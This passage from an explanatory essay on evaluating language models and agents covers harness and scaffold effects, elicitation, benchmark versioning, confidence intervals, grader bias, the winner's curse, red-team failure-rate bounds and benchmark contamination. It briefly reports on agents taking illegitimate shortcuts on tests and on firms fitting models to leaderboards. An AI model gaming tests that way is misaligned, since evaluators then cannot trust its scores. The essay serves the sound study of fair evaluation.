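The environment is especially hard to match for agents that use the web. BrowseComp, a set of questions that require web research, has no fixed collection of documents, so a score depends partly on the search service and on what is on the web that day. BrowseComp-Plus supplies a fixed collection, which makes results easier to compare but leaves out some of the mess that agents meet in real use. Zhu and colleagues reply that models need matched conditions, not identical experiences. Evaluators can host a realistic copy of a website or run both models on the live web in repeated, paired trials, though these designs don't support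 exactly the same claims.

The paper calls for matched budgets but doesn't specify a unit. The unit matters because two models given the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, may cost very different amounts to run, while the same sum of money buys more attempts from a cheaper model. For the clinic, cost per letter is probably the most sensible unit.

### One model, several scores

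*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026), which gathers evaluation results from many sources into a common format, provides a fair amount of evidence on how much these details matter. One example is Meta's LLaMA 65B, released in 2023, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The difference came from the test harness, the software that runs a benchmark on a model and scores the answers. Harnesses can differ, for instance, in how they determine the model's answer: one may take the letter that the model writes, while another may compare the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each option.

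Guessing among MMLU's four options scores 25 on average, so LLaMA 65B was either 39 or 24 points better than chance. If a rival model scored 55, its maker could accurately quote LLaMA's lower score to present the rival as clearly better, while a critic could accurately quote the higher score to present it as clearly worse.

Scores can also differ because of the unit. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better, and researchers often use it to check how much damage they did by compressing a model. They add up the model's prediction loss over the whole text, divide this total L by the number of units N, and take the exponential:

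perplexity = e^(L/N)

N can be the number of tokens or the number of words. Batzner and colleagues compare the two conventions on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

For each model, L is the same in both columns and only the denominator differs. Suppose a researcher compresses Llama-2-7B and measures a perplexity of 7 per token. The compression has made the model worse, but anyone who compares 7 with 8.79 will think it made the model better.

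The choice of unit also affects the comparison between the two models. Llama's perplexity is about half of OPT's per token but 72% of OPT's per word. The figures imply that Llama splits the text into about 1.28 tokens per word, compared with 1.05 for OPT, and smaller pieces are easier to predict on average. So applying the same formula to both models isn't enough for a fair comparison if the unit of measurement depends on the model.

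In a more systematic check, Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public suite with its own harness, and compared the results with HELM's official records item by item. They could not compare results on one benchmark because the rerun had selected different examples. It used the same recipe, but the order of the rows had changed somewhere in the data-processing software. On a reasoning benchmark, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained empty answers with scores of zero, while the rerun produced answers with low but non-zero scores. The official zeros apparently came from a fault in how the model had been running, but a reader who saw only the summary score would have attributed them to the model itself.

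On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of item scores agreed, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the answers. Comparing only the average scores could hide this kind of disagreement completely, because items that change from right to wrong cancel out items that change the other way. Smaller discrepancies remained on other benchmarks, and their cause can't always be found when the original records lack details of how the model ran.

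These cases were picked to illustrate a problem, so we can't tell from them how often published scores are wrong by 15 points. The HELM rerun is still worrying, because single-turn questions with a public recipe should be close to the easiest case for reproducing a result. When an agent makes fifty tool calls, many more things can differ.

### Scaffolds that help one model and hurt another

Changing the scaffold can affect models' scores by different amounts, so the choice of scaffold can change how the models rank. Batzner and colleagues report an example from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. They ran two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, in both Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, and another called CORE-Agent. Claude Code was cheaper than CORE-Agent with both models, but it substantially raised one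 model's accuracy and lowered the other's.

Some invented scores show what this does to a comparison:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 62 | 57 |
| Model N | 58 | 66 |

Model M beats model N by four points in scaffold A, but N beats M by nine in scaffold B. If each model uses its better scaffold, N wins 66 to 62. An evaluator who repeats the test many times using only scaffold A will become very confident that M is better, without learning that the result depends on the scaffold.

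Scaffolds can also differ in ways that accuracy doesn't show. On CocoaBench, another agent benchmark, the scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw reached the same reported accuracy with the model GPT-5.4, but Codex cost less and was faster on average. A clinic with thousands of letters might choose Codex for that reason.

Zhu and colleagues say that their position doesn't depend on whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in scores. That is true of their definitions, but the practical value of a model ranking does depend on it. If reversals like the one in the table are common, a ranking from one scaffold is little use to someone who uses another. They acknowledge that no reference scaffold is neutral and that the one chosen may suit some model families better than others.

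They are also a reason not to use a commercial agent as the reference. If its makers built it around one model, testing another model in it may mostly measure how well that model fits the agent. The Opus results suggest that fit can vary even between two models from the same company. Testing every model in several scaffolds would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of scaffold, but the number of runs grows quickly. Ten models in five scaffolds, with three runs of each combination, would take 150 runs of the benchmark.

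### Equal treatment against best performance

For some purposes, equal treatment is the wrong ideal even when it is affordable and practical. Suppose the clinic's IT supplier wrote its prompt while working with model M. Given the same prompt, model N gets the required format wrong and scores 58, though it would have scored 65 with a prompt adapted to it. It isn't obvious whether 58 or 65 is the fair score for N.

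Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. The case for it is strongest when evaluators are looking for dangerous abilities. A model may appear unable to help hackers because the prompt didn't suit it, and a determined attacker will work to find a better one. Identical prompts make the most sense when nobody will adapt the setup to each model. For example, a company that wants to replace the model in a product needs to know how the new model performs with the company's existing prompts.

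The Network resolves part of this conflict by requiring that scoring always be the same, while allowing the way answers are generated to vary with the purpose. Evaluators must use the same criteria and the same graders so that they compare the answers and not how strictly they were marked.

This rule seems right, but its two parts are harder to separate than it suggests. Suppose a model picks the right appointment but leaves out a bracket in its tool call, and the parsing program rejects the call. The program applies the same rules to every model, but it penalises models that format their output in ways its author didn't anticipate. Evaluators could disagree about whether this is a failure of the model or a defect in the scoring. A single grader used for every model can also be biased, and the Network wants evaluators to check for bias when the grader is a language model.

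Elicitation can also be unfair. If an evaluator spends a week on the prompts for one model and an hour on those for another, the scores partly measure the evaluator's effort. A reasonable compromise is to let the prompts differ but give each model the same number of rounds of prompt improvement, on the same practice items and with the same budget. Evaluators will still do better with models they know well, but they can write the procedure down so that others can judge whether it was fair.

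According to the Network, improving a prompt on the same items that produce the final score is among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the items into three separate sets. Evaluators explore by hand with two to five items, tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of all the items, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final test. With 200 referral letters, that could mean 4 letters for exploring, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final test. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and 46 letters would give a rather imprecise score. An evaluator with thousands of letters could tune on a much smaller share.

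Under the guidance, evaluators should also record every change they made, why they made it and what effect it had, including the settings they tried and discarded. Without this record, a reader can't tell whether a score of 65 came from one sensible correction or from the prompt that happened to score highest out of forty.

### The principles in NIST's draft

The Network builds on a NIST draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), which was released on 30 January 2026 and open for comment until 31 March. The Network's July guidance still cited this initial draft, and no final version appears to have followed. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST also announced a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task, with comments open until 22 February.

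AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks for both language models and agents. The Network leaves agents out of its scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to NIST's draft and other works for the additional problems that agents raise. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft's principles include comparability, external validity and cost control. The Network adopts all three. Comparability applies across models, versions and points in time. External validity means that the protocol should resemble the conditions of real use as far as is practical, and cost control means that evaluators should weigh thoroughness against the computing and staff time it takes.

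These principles often conflict. For the clinic, testing each agent as the clinic would run it, with the maker's own prompts and a live booking system, improves external validity. But a frozen copy of the booking system makes the agents easier to compare, because they all see the same free slots. Controlling costs limits the number of letters and repeated runs, and the time for elicitation. The Network leaves open which items evaluators with little money should prioritise, and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

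Reasoning effort illustrates the conflict. Higher effort generally improves results and costs more, and the improvement varies by subject. Setting every model to its maximum treats them equally, but if the clinic would never pay for the maximum, the winner may not be the best agent at the price it can afford. Internet access raises a similar problem. An agent that will search the web in real use should arguably do so in the test, but it may then find the answers online. Smith reports that the draft treats internet access as a particularly consequential decision for this reason.

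Which principle should give way depends partly on the candidate boundary. A buyer of finished agents can let the makers choose their own prompts and memory, and spend its effort on making the letters and the booking system realistic. A researcher who wants to attribute a difference to the models needs the shared scaffold, even if no customer would ever use it. Default settings don't always give the best external validity. The Network considers elicitation important even for measuring typical performance, because the observed performance should match how the model would do in practice. An evaluator who uses a careless prompt that no competent customer would keep is unlikely to get that match.

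### Linking old and new versions of a benchmark

Benchmarks also change over time, as maintainers correct errors, update the grader or replace tasks that have become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 among the tests in its current index, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierCode 1.1 among its legacy evaluations. If one model was scored on the old version of a benchmark and a newer model on the new version, the gap between their scores combines the difference between the models with the difference between the tests.

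Adding new results to an old ranking is safe only if the revision affects every candidate about equally, and the evidence on scaffolds and harnesses gives good reason to doubt that. Zhu and colleagues propose checking it with a bridge test. Maintainers choose some anchor systems and run each of them on both versions, using the same tasks where possible. They then look at how far each anchor's score moved and whether the order changed. Here are two invented outcomes:

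| Anchor | Old version | New version, first outcome | New version, second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 61 | 66 |
| Q | 60 | 52 | 45 |
| R | 50 | 41 | 52 |

In the first outcome, every anchor loses eight or nine points and the order stays the same. The new version is harder by about the same amount for all three. Maintainers may present the two versions as a linked series, as long as they label the versions and publish the bridge results. In the second outcome, P loses four points, Q loses 15 and R gains two, which puts R ahead of Q. No single correction could convert old scores into new ones, so the new version needs its own ranking.

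Zhu and colleagues don't say how uniform the shifts must be. Anchors that score between 50 and 70 provide little evidence about a new model that scores 95, for which a nine-point shift may not be possible. It's therefore best to choose anchors from across the whole range of scores and to add stronger ones as they appear. Anchors must also remain available. Companies withdraw old proprietary models, so it helps to include some open-weight ones and to keep the software that runs them unchanged.

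A bridge can't change what a score measures. If the anchors were complete agents, it can link two rankings of agents but can't turn either into a ranking of models. Within that limit, the same method works for two harnesses as well as for two versions. For example, running several models through both of the MMLU harnesses that gave LLaMA 65B different scores would show whether one harness only gave every model a lower score or also changed their order.

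### Checking whether two published scores are comparable

The questions below are based on the details Zhu and colleagues want every report to specify and on the Network's guidance. If the answer to any of the first three is "no", the results can't be compared directly unless a bridge test covers the difference. If the publisher doesn't provide enough information to answer the others, a four-point gap means very little, because changing only the harness once moved a score by 15 points.

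1. Do both scores belong to the same kind of candidate, either models in a shared scaffold or complete agents?
2. Do they come from the same version of the benchmark and the same set of tasks?
3. Did the evaluators use the same harness, grader, metric and unit?
4. For models, did the prompts, settings, memory, tools, parsing, retries and environment match? For complete agents, did the makers work under the same outside rules?
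5. Did both candidates have the same budget and number of attempts? The best of five attempts isn't comparable with a single attempt.
6. Did the evaluators put similar effort into eliciting good performance from both, and did they do it on items that they left out of the final test?
7. Is the gap larger than chance could easily produce?

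## Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose the clinic tests two complete agents, A and B, on the same 200 referral letters. A handles 62% correctly and B 58%. Even if the clinic held everything else equal, it can't yet conclude that A is better, because another 200 letters might have given a different result.

The success rate on a sample of items usually differs from the rate in the population they came from, and this difference is called sampling error. Imagine an agent that would handle exactly 60% of all the clinic's letters correctly. A random batch of 200 may contain a few more easy letters than usual, or a few more hard ones, so the agent will rarely score exactly 60%. The typical size of the deviation is the standard error. For pass/fail scores it is

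SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points. About 95% of batches will give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so between about 53% and 67%.

In practice the clinic knows the score and wants the true rate, so it reports the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This range is a 95% confidence interval, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate for about 95% of samples. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many letters. With only 46 letters, A's 62% would be uncertain by 14 points either way.

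The formula is also less reliable for small tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to compare many ways of computing intervals for fewer than 100 items. The popular bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the items, produced intervals that were too narrow in nearly every setting. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail score and the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two systems tested on the same items.

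### The four-point gap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for comparing two scores. If the clinic knew only the two percentages, it would have to treat them as independent:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(0.0343² + 0.0349²) = 0.049

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 9.6 points. A's lead is therefore 4 points, plus or minus 9.6, so the data are compatible with anything from a 5.6-point lead for B to a 13.6-point lead for A.

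But the clinic knows more than that, because both agents processed the same letters:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 104 | 20 |
| A wrong | 12 | 64 |

The agents had the same result on 168 letters, so the gap comes entirely from the other 32. Let d be the share of letters on which they differ, 32/200 = 0.16, and let D be the gap, (20 − 12)/200 = 0.04. The paired standard error is

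SE_paired = √((d − D²)/n) = √((0.16 − 0.0016)/200) = 0.028

The lead is now 4 points, plus or minus 5.5. Pairing has removed over 40% of the uncertainty without adding any letters, but the interval still includes zero. A rough check is to treat the 32 disagreements as coin flips. If the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about 22% of the time.

To find how many letters would put the interval just clear of zero at the same rate of disagreement, set 1.96 standard errors equal to the gap and solve for n:

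n = 1.96² × (d − D²)/D² = 3.84 × 0.1584/0.0016 ≈ 380

It would be unwise to stop at 380, though. If A's true lead is 4 points, the lead in a sample will be smaller than that about half the time, and the clinic would then fail to detect it. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the formula needs an extra 0.84, the value that a standard bell curve exceeds 20% of the time:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − D²)/D² ≈ 780

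Without pairing, the clinic would need about 2,350 letters for each agent.

The clinic may need more than 780 letters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's own pass/fail results. For A, p(1 − p) is 0.236, but the variance of the paired difference in the table is 0.158, so A and B agree more often than a typical pair. For a typical pair, the clinic would need about 1,160 letters. Miller reaches a similar figure under different assumptions, 969 questions for a three-point gap, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

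An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the agents are equally good, because A might be nine points better. If the two cost the same and the clinic has to choose today, A is still the better bet.

### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

Suppose each system always gives the same output when it is given the same letter again. A's lead over B on these 200 letters is then exactly four points. The 5.5 points of uncertainty are about A's lead on other letters, such as those that will arrive next month.

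*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formalises this distinction. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected success rate on the items in the test, and generalised accuracy is its expected success rate on the wider population of similar items. An estimate of benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a system may answer the same item differently each time. An estimate of generalised accuracy is also uncertain because the test includes only a sample of those items. Two systems can therefore clearly differ in benchmark accuracy even when there is only weak evidence that they differ in generalised accuracy.

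Sometimes only the fixed items matter, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with published questions. But the clinic wants generalised accuracy, because it already knows what to do with the 200 old letters. Generalised accuracy still covers only letters like those in the sample, so a test on one clinic's letters is weak evidence of accuracy at a children's hospital.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, compares ways of calculating the intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The usual method takes the average score and divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. Its intervals were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because they allow for variation in the choice of items, which is irrelevant when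 the test is fixed. The method is valid for generalised accuracy, but running each item several times made the intervals narrower, and a generalised linear mixed model made them narrower still. The methods gave similar accuracy estimates.

### The mixed model

A mixed model estimates the systems' abilities and the items' difficulty together. A simple version is

log(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) = β_j + u_i,  with u_i ~ N(0, σ²)

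Here p_ij is the probability that system j solves item i, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The ability of system j, β_j, is a "fixed effect", meaning that the model estimates a separate number for each system. The easiness of item i, u_i, is a "random effect", meaning that the model treats these values as draws from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². A large σ² means that the items vary a lot in difficulty.

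If β_j is 1, the system has a 73% chance of answering an item of average difficulty correctly, where u_i is 0. It has an 88% chance on an easier item with u_i = 1 and a 50% chance on a harder one with u_i = −1. Averaging these probabilities over the whole bell curve gives the system's generalised accuracy. Averaging them over the items in the test gives its benchmark accuracy.

Researchers can add terms to a statistical model for other things that affect the results. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) does this to compare language models that answered yes/no questions about 200 research papers. Its statistical model has a fixed effect for each language model and each question, and a random effect for each paper, because some papers are harder to interpret than others.

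Besides narrowing intervals, the mixed model estimates how hard each item is, which can reveal faulty questions. In the NIST study, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. The mixed model also separates variation between items from inconsistency on the same item. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". On the penguin task, they were more consistent on each question, but their success varied more from question to question. An evaluator who wants a more precise score should therefore favor adding questions for the penguin task and adding runs for the fallacies task.

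These benefits depend on assumptions. The items must be roughly a random sample from the population of interest, and their difficulties should roughly follow a bell curve. After the model accounts for the system and the item, the remaining randomness in each result must be independent of the others. The simple version also assumes that an item that is hard for A is hard for B to the same degree, which is doubtful when the agents have different tools. NIST says that evaluators can check some assumptions, and reports the gain in precision for well-specified models. If the assumptions are badly wrong, a narrow interval may understate the uncertainty.

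### Repeated runs and related items

Running the same item several times reduces the error that comes from inconsistent answers, but not the error that comes from the choice of items. If σ_i² is the variance of a system's score on a single run of item i, the average of K runs has variance σ_i²/K. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds.

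Running each item several times can still help a great deal when few items are available. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang found that in paired comparisons the models' inconsistency typically contributes more noise than the choice of items, so repeated runs are often worthwhile.

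The clinic should average the ten runs for each letter and then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages, because ten runs of 200 letters are not 2,000 independent results. Setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness is a poor solution. Miller shows that it can turn inconsistency on each item into larger differences between items, which repeated runs can't reduce, and it may change the average score.

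In safety tests, repeated runs also reveal failures that a single run misses. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that a small open model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, failed about 5.5% of the time on repeated prompts even at temperature zero. A single run can estimate the average failure rate correctly, but many prompts that occasionally cause failures will look safe. If a prompt causes a failure in 5% of independent attempts, someone who tries it ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one failure.

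Related items create the same problem as repeated runs. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the standard error on DROP was 0.44 points with the ordinary formula but 1.34 points, about three times as large, when the calculation allowed for these groups. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the adjusted standard error was nearly twice the ordinary one.

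A rough correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose 20 doctors wrote ten of the clinic's 200 letters each, and the differences between A and B have a correlation of 0.1 within each doctor's letters. The design effect is 1.9, so the 200 letters provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. The paired interval widens from 5.5 to 7.6 points either way.

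### Errors of the grader

All the calculations so far assume that the marks are right. Increasing the number of letters reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove a grader's systematic mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse a language model that marks answers as correct or incorrect. If θ is the true success rate, q₁ is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, then the expected score is

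p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If the true rates of correct answers are 62% for A and 58% for B, their expected scores are 67.2% and 64.8%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. Now suppose the grader still rejects 70% of A's wrong answers but only 60% of B's. B's expected score rises to 69%, so the worse agent ranks higher.

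Different error rates for different systems are a realistic worry. The AI Security Institute notes that automated graders tend to favour outputs from models of their own family, and may prefer longer answers or a particular style. If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In practice, evaluators estimate q₀ and q₁ from a sample of answers that people have also marked, which adds uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, an interval less than ten points wide requires about 200 human-marked answers, even with unlimited machine-marked ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that error rates measured on one model also apply to another. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can make the worse one score higher.

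High agreement between the grader and people doesn't rule this out. In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, several common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect", when the risk of a false finding was highest. For pass/fail marks, better agreement reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference. People mark a random subset of the answers, and the evaluator uses the average difference between human and machine marks to correct the machine's score on the full set. The confidence interval then includes the uncertainty of the correction.

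Graders that follow fixed rules can be worse. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), an audit of tests that combine text and images, found that one official scoring program added 22 points to one model's score and subtracted 19 from another's. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) applied revised grading criteria to old records of agents handling airline customers. The new criteria changed 77 of 800 results, in both directions, and reversed the ranking of two models.

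Physicists audited 152 apparent errors by leading models on three benchmarks drawn from public sources and found that 148 were faults of the grader or the benchmark (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On that benchmark, PHYBench, the corrections raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 26.5% to 90.2% and moved it from last of three models to first. The audit covered only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had repeatedly failed, so removing the flawed ones may have favoured it. The three corrected scores are also within three points of one another on 87 questions, so chance could easily account for the new order.

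### Picking the winner among many

If ten agents would each handle 60% of all letters correctly and the clinic tests them on 200 letters, the best score will average about 65% by luck alone, provided their results are independent. This is called the winner's curse. The effect is smaller when the agents tend to fail on the same letters, but it doesn't disappear. The same thing happens when someone chooses the best of forty prompts.

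*SOTA or Luck?* by Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimates the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 systems had scores. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and re-ranked the systems each time. The winner of each draw tended to score higher on the drawn tasks than on the full set. They scaled this excess to the full 500 tasks and concluded that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 percentage points too high.

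Seven of the 13 rises in the leading score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. The test couldn't determine the order of the 13 systems in the top group. Xu and colleagues used 80% intervals to form the groups, so the more usual 95% would probably have put even more systems at the top. In a check on 14 benchmarks, they ranked the systems on half of the tasks and measured the winners again on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. A test with secret items has the same problem, because the luck comes from the sampling.

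Making many comparisons also produces false differences. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and if all ten are equally good, tests with a 5% error rate will on average find about two "significant" gaps. Standard corrections require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* compared each model only with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and used Dunnett's test, which is designed for comparisons with one baseline. When all pairs are compared and the systems answered the same items, the Bonferroni correction is often too strict, and Arawjo suggests methods that account for the overlap. If there are enough letters, the simplest safeguard is to choose the winner on one batch and estimate its accuracy on a fresh one.

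### When no failure occurs

Suppose an agent flags all 300 urgent letters in a test. The observed failure rate is zero, and the standard error formula gives zero too, which is absurd. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. With 300 such trials, the bound is about 1%, so the test can't support a claim that the rate is any lower. A clinic that receives 2,000 urgent letters a year might still miss 20 of them. Only urgent letters count as trials here, so if only 30 of the 300 test letters were urgent, the bound would be about 10%.

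Medicine has long used the rule. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that a trial with no adverse events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, so a result with no failures puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the failure rate. A model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts would still pass without a failure 59% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, more than there are in any of the eight test suites Kaur examined.

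Kaur does not conclude that clean results are worthless. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower failure rate by about 14 if the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. Comparing two models is harder than putting a bound on one model's failure rate. Detecting a reduction from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts for each model.

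The trials must also be independent. A human attacker who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has carried out one trial. The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, so without further assumptions, a test with no failures doesn't limit the failure rate on other kinds of prompts.

### Errors that more items leave in place

Adding items can't remove uncertainty that comes from something else. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 agent benchmarks with a mixed model that includes the scaffold. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the candidates. It was 0.94–0.99 for rankings of complete agents but only 0.15–0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

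σ_M²/(σ_M² + σ_MA²/n_a)

where σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MA² is the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n_a is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold limits reliability to 0.5 however many tasks there are, while four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.8. In the real data, infinitely many extra tasks would have improved reliability by at most about 0.1. The nine benchmarks from one of the two leaderboards had only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates for individual benchmarks are rough. They still suggest that an evaluator who wants to rank models should often spend money on another scaffold before buying more tasks.

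No statistical method can fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the clinic judged how well an agent spots emergencies by whether it flags letters containing the word "urgent". With 20,000 letters, the clinic would know the agent's score to within a point, but not how often the agent misses a patient whose doctor described the signs of a stroke without using that word.

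## Keeping systems from being fitted to the test

The calculations about the clinic's 200 referral letters depend on those letters being a fair sample of the ones that will arrive later. They stop being a fair sample if the makers of agent A obtain them and adjust the agent until it handles them well. Its score will then rise by more than its performance on next month's letters, and the confidence interval will not reflect the difference. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) states as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

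Developers are especially likely to fit their systems to a shared test, because they all know which score they have to raise. Some ways of raising it are cheating, but others are ordinary engineering, and developers can do some of them by accident.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on agents that take illegitimate shortcuts, describes several ways it happens. A model may train on the published items, on a dataset derived from the benchmark, or on paraphrases, which a search for identical text won't find. Information about the test can also leak when no item is in the training data, if a developer repeatedly submits to the same hidden test and keeps the changes that raise the score.

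If an agent handles 60% of letters correctly but has memorised the right result for 40 of the 200 test letters, its expected score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. The clinic can test it on fresh letters to see whether the score drops, but with 200 fresh letters the margin of error on the difference is about nine points, so the clinic could easily miss the eight-point drop.

A developer can also search its training data for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The researchers looked for identical passages and near-duplicates, and also compared the meaning of the tasks, using the full text of each. This is more thorough than matching strings, but it covers only those 1,535 tasks, so it can't rule out that a model was trained on the items earlier,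 for instance in text from the web. Outsiders usually can't run such a check on a proprietary model because they can't see its training data.

### Practising the format

A model can gain an advantage without ever seeing a test item, by practising the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it malpractice. They compared 56 base models, which are models without further training as chatbots, on MMLU and the school maths problems of GSM8K. Their formula for a model's accuracy A was

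A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, c is the amount at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same practice before testing it. The models practised on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models, many of which had scored no better than guessing, improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant.

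A further experiment makes it less likely that the newer models had simply memorised MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no apparent advantage in the original format, where a model doesn't choose among lettered options. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style, the newer models did better than the older ones. Memorised questions wouldn't easily explain an advantage that appears in only one format.

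These models are old and small by current standards, and a lead that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The study still shows that it can be badly wrong to read seven extra points on MMLU as seven points' worth of extra knowledge. Practising on thousands of referral letters, however, does make an agent better at handling them for a clinic. Practice makes a score misleading mainly when people use it as evidence of something broader than the task.

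### Many private entries and one published score

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public leaderboard based on votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which on the usual scale says that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/400))

where s_i and s_j are the models' scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 50 points about 57%.

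Singh and colleagues combined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic labs. Several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

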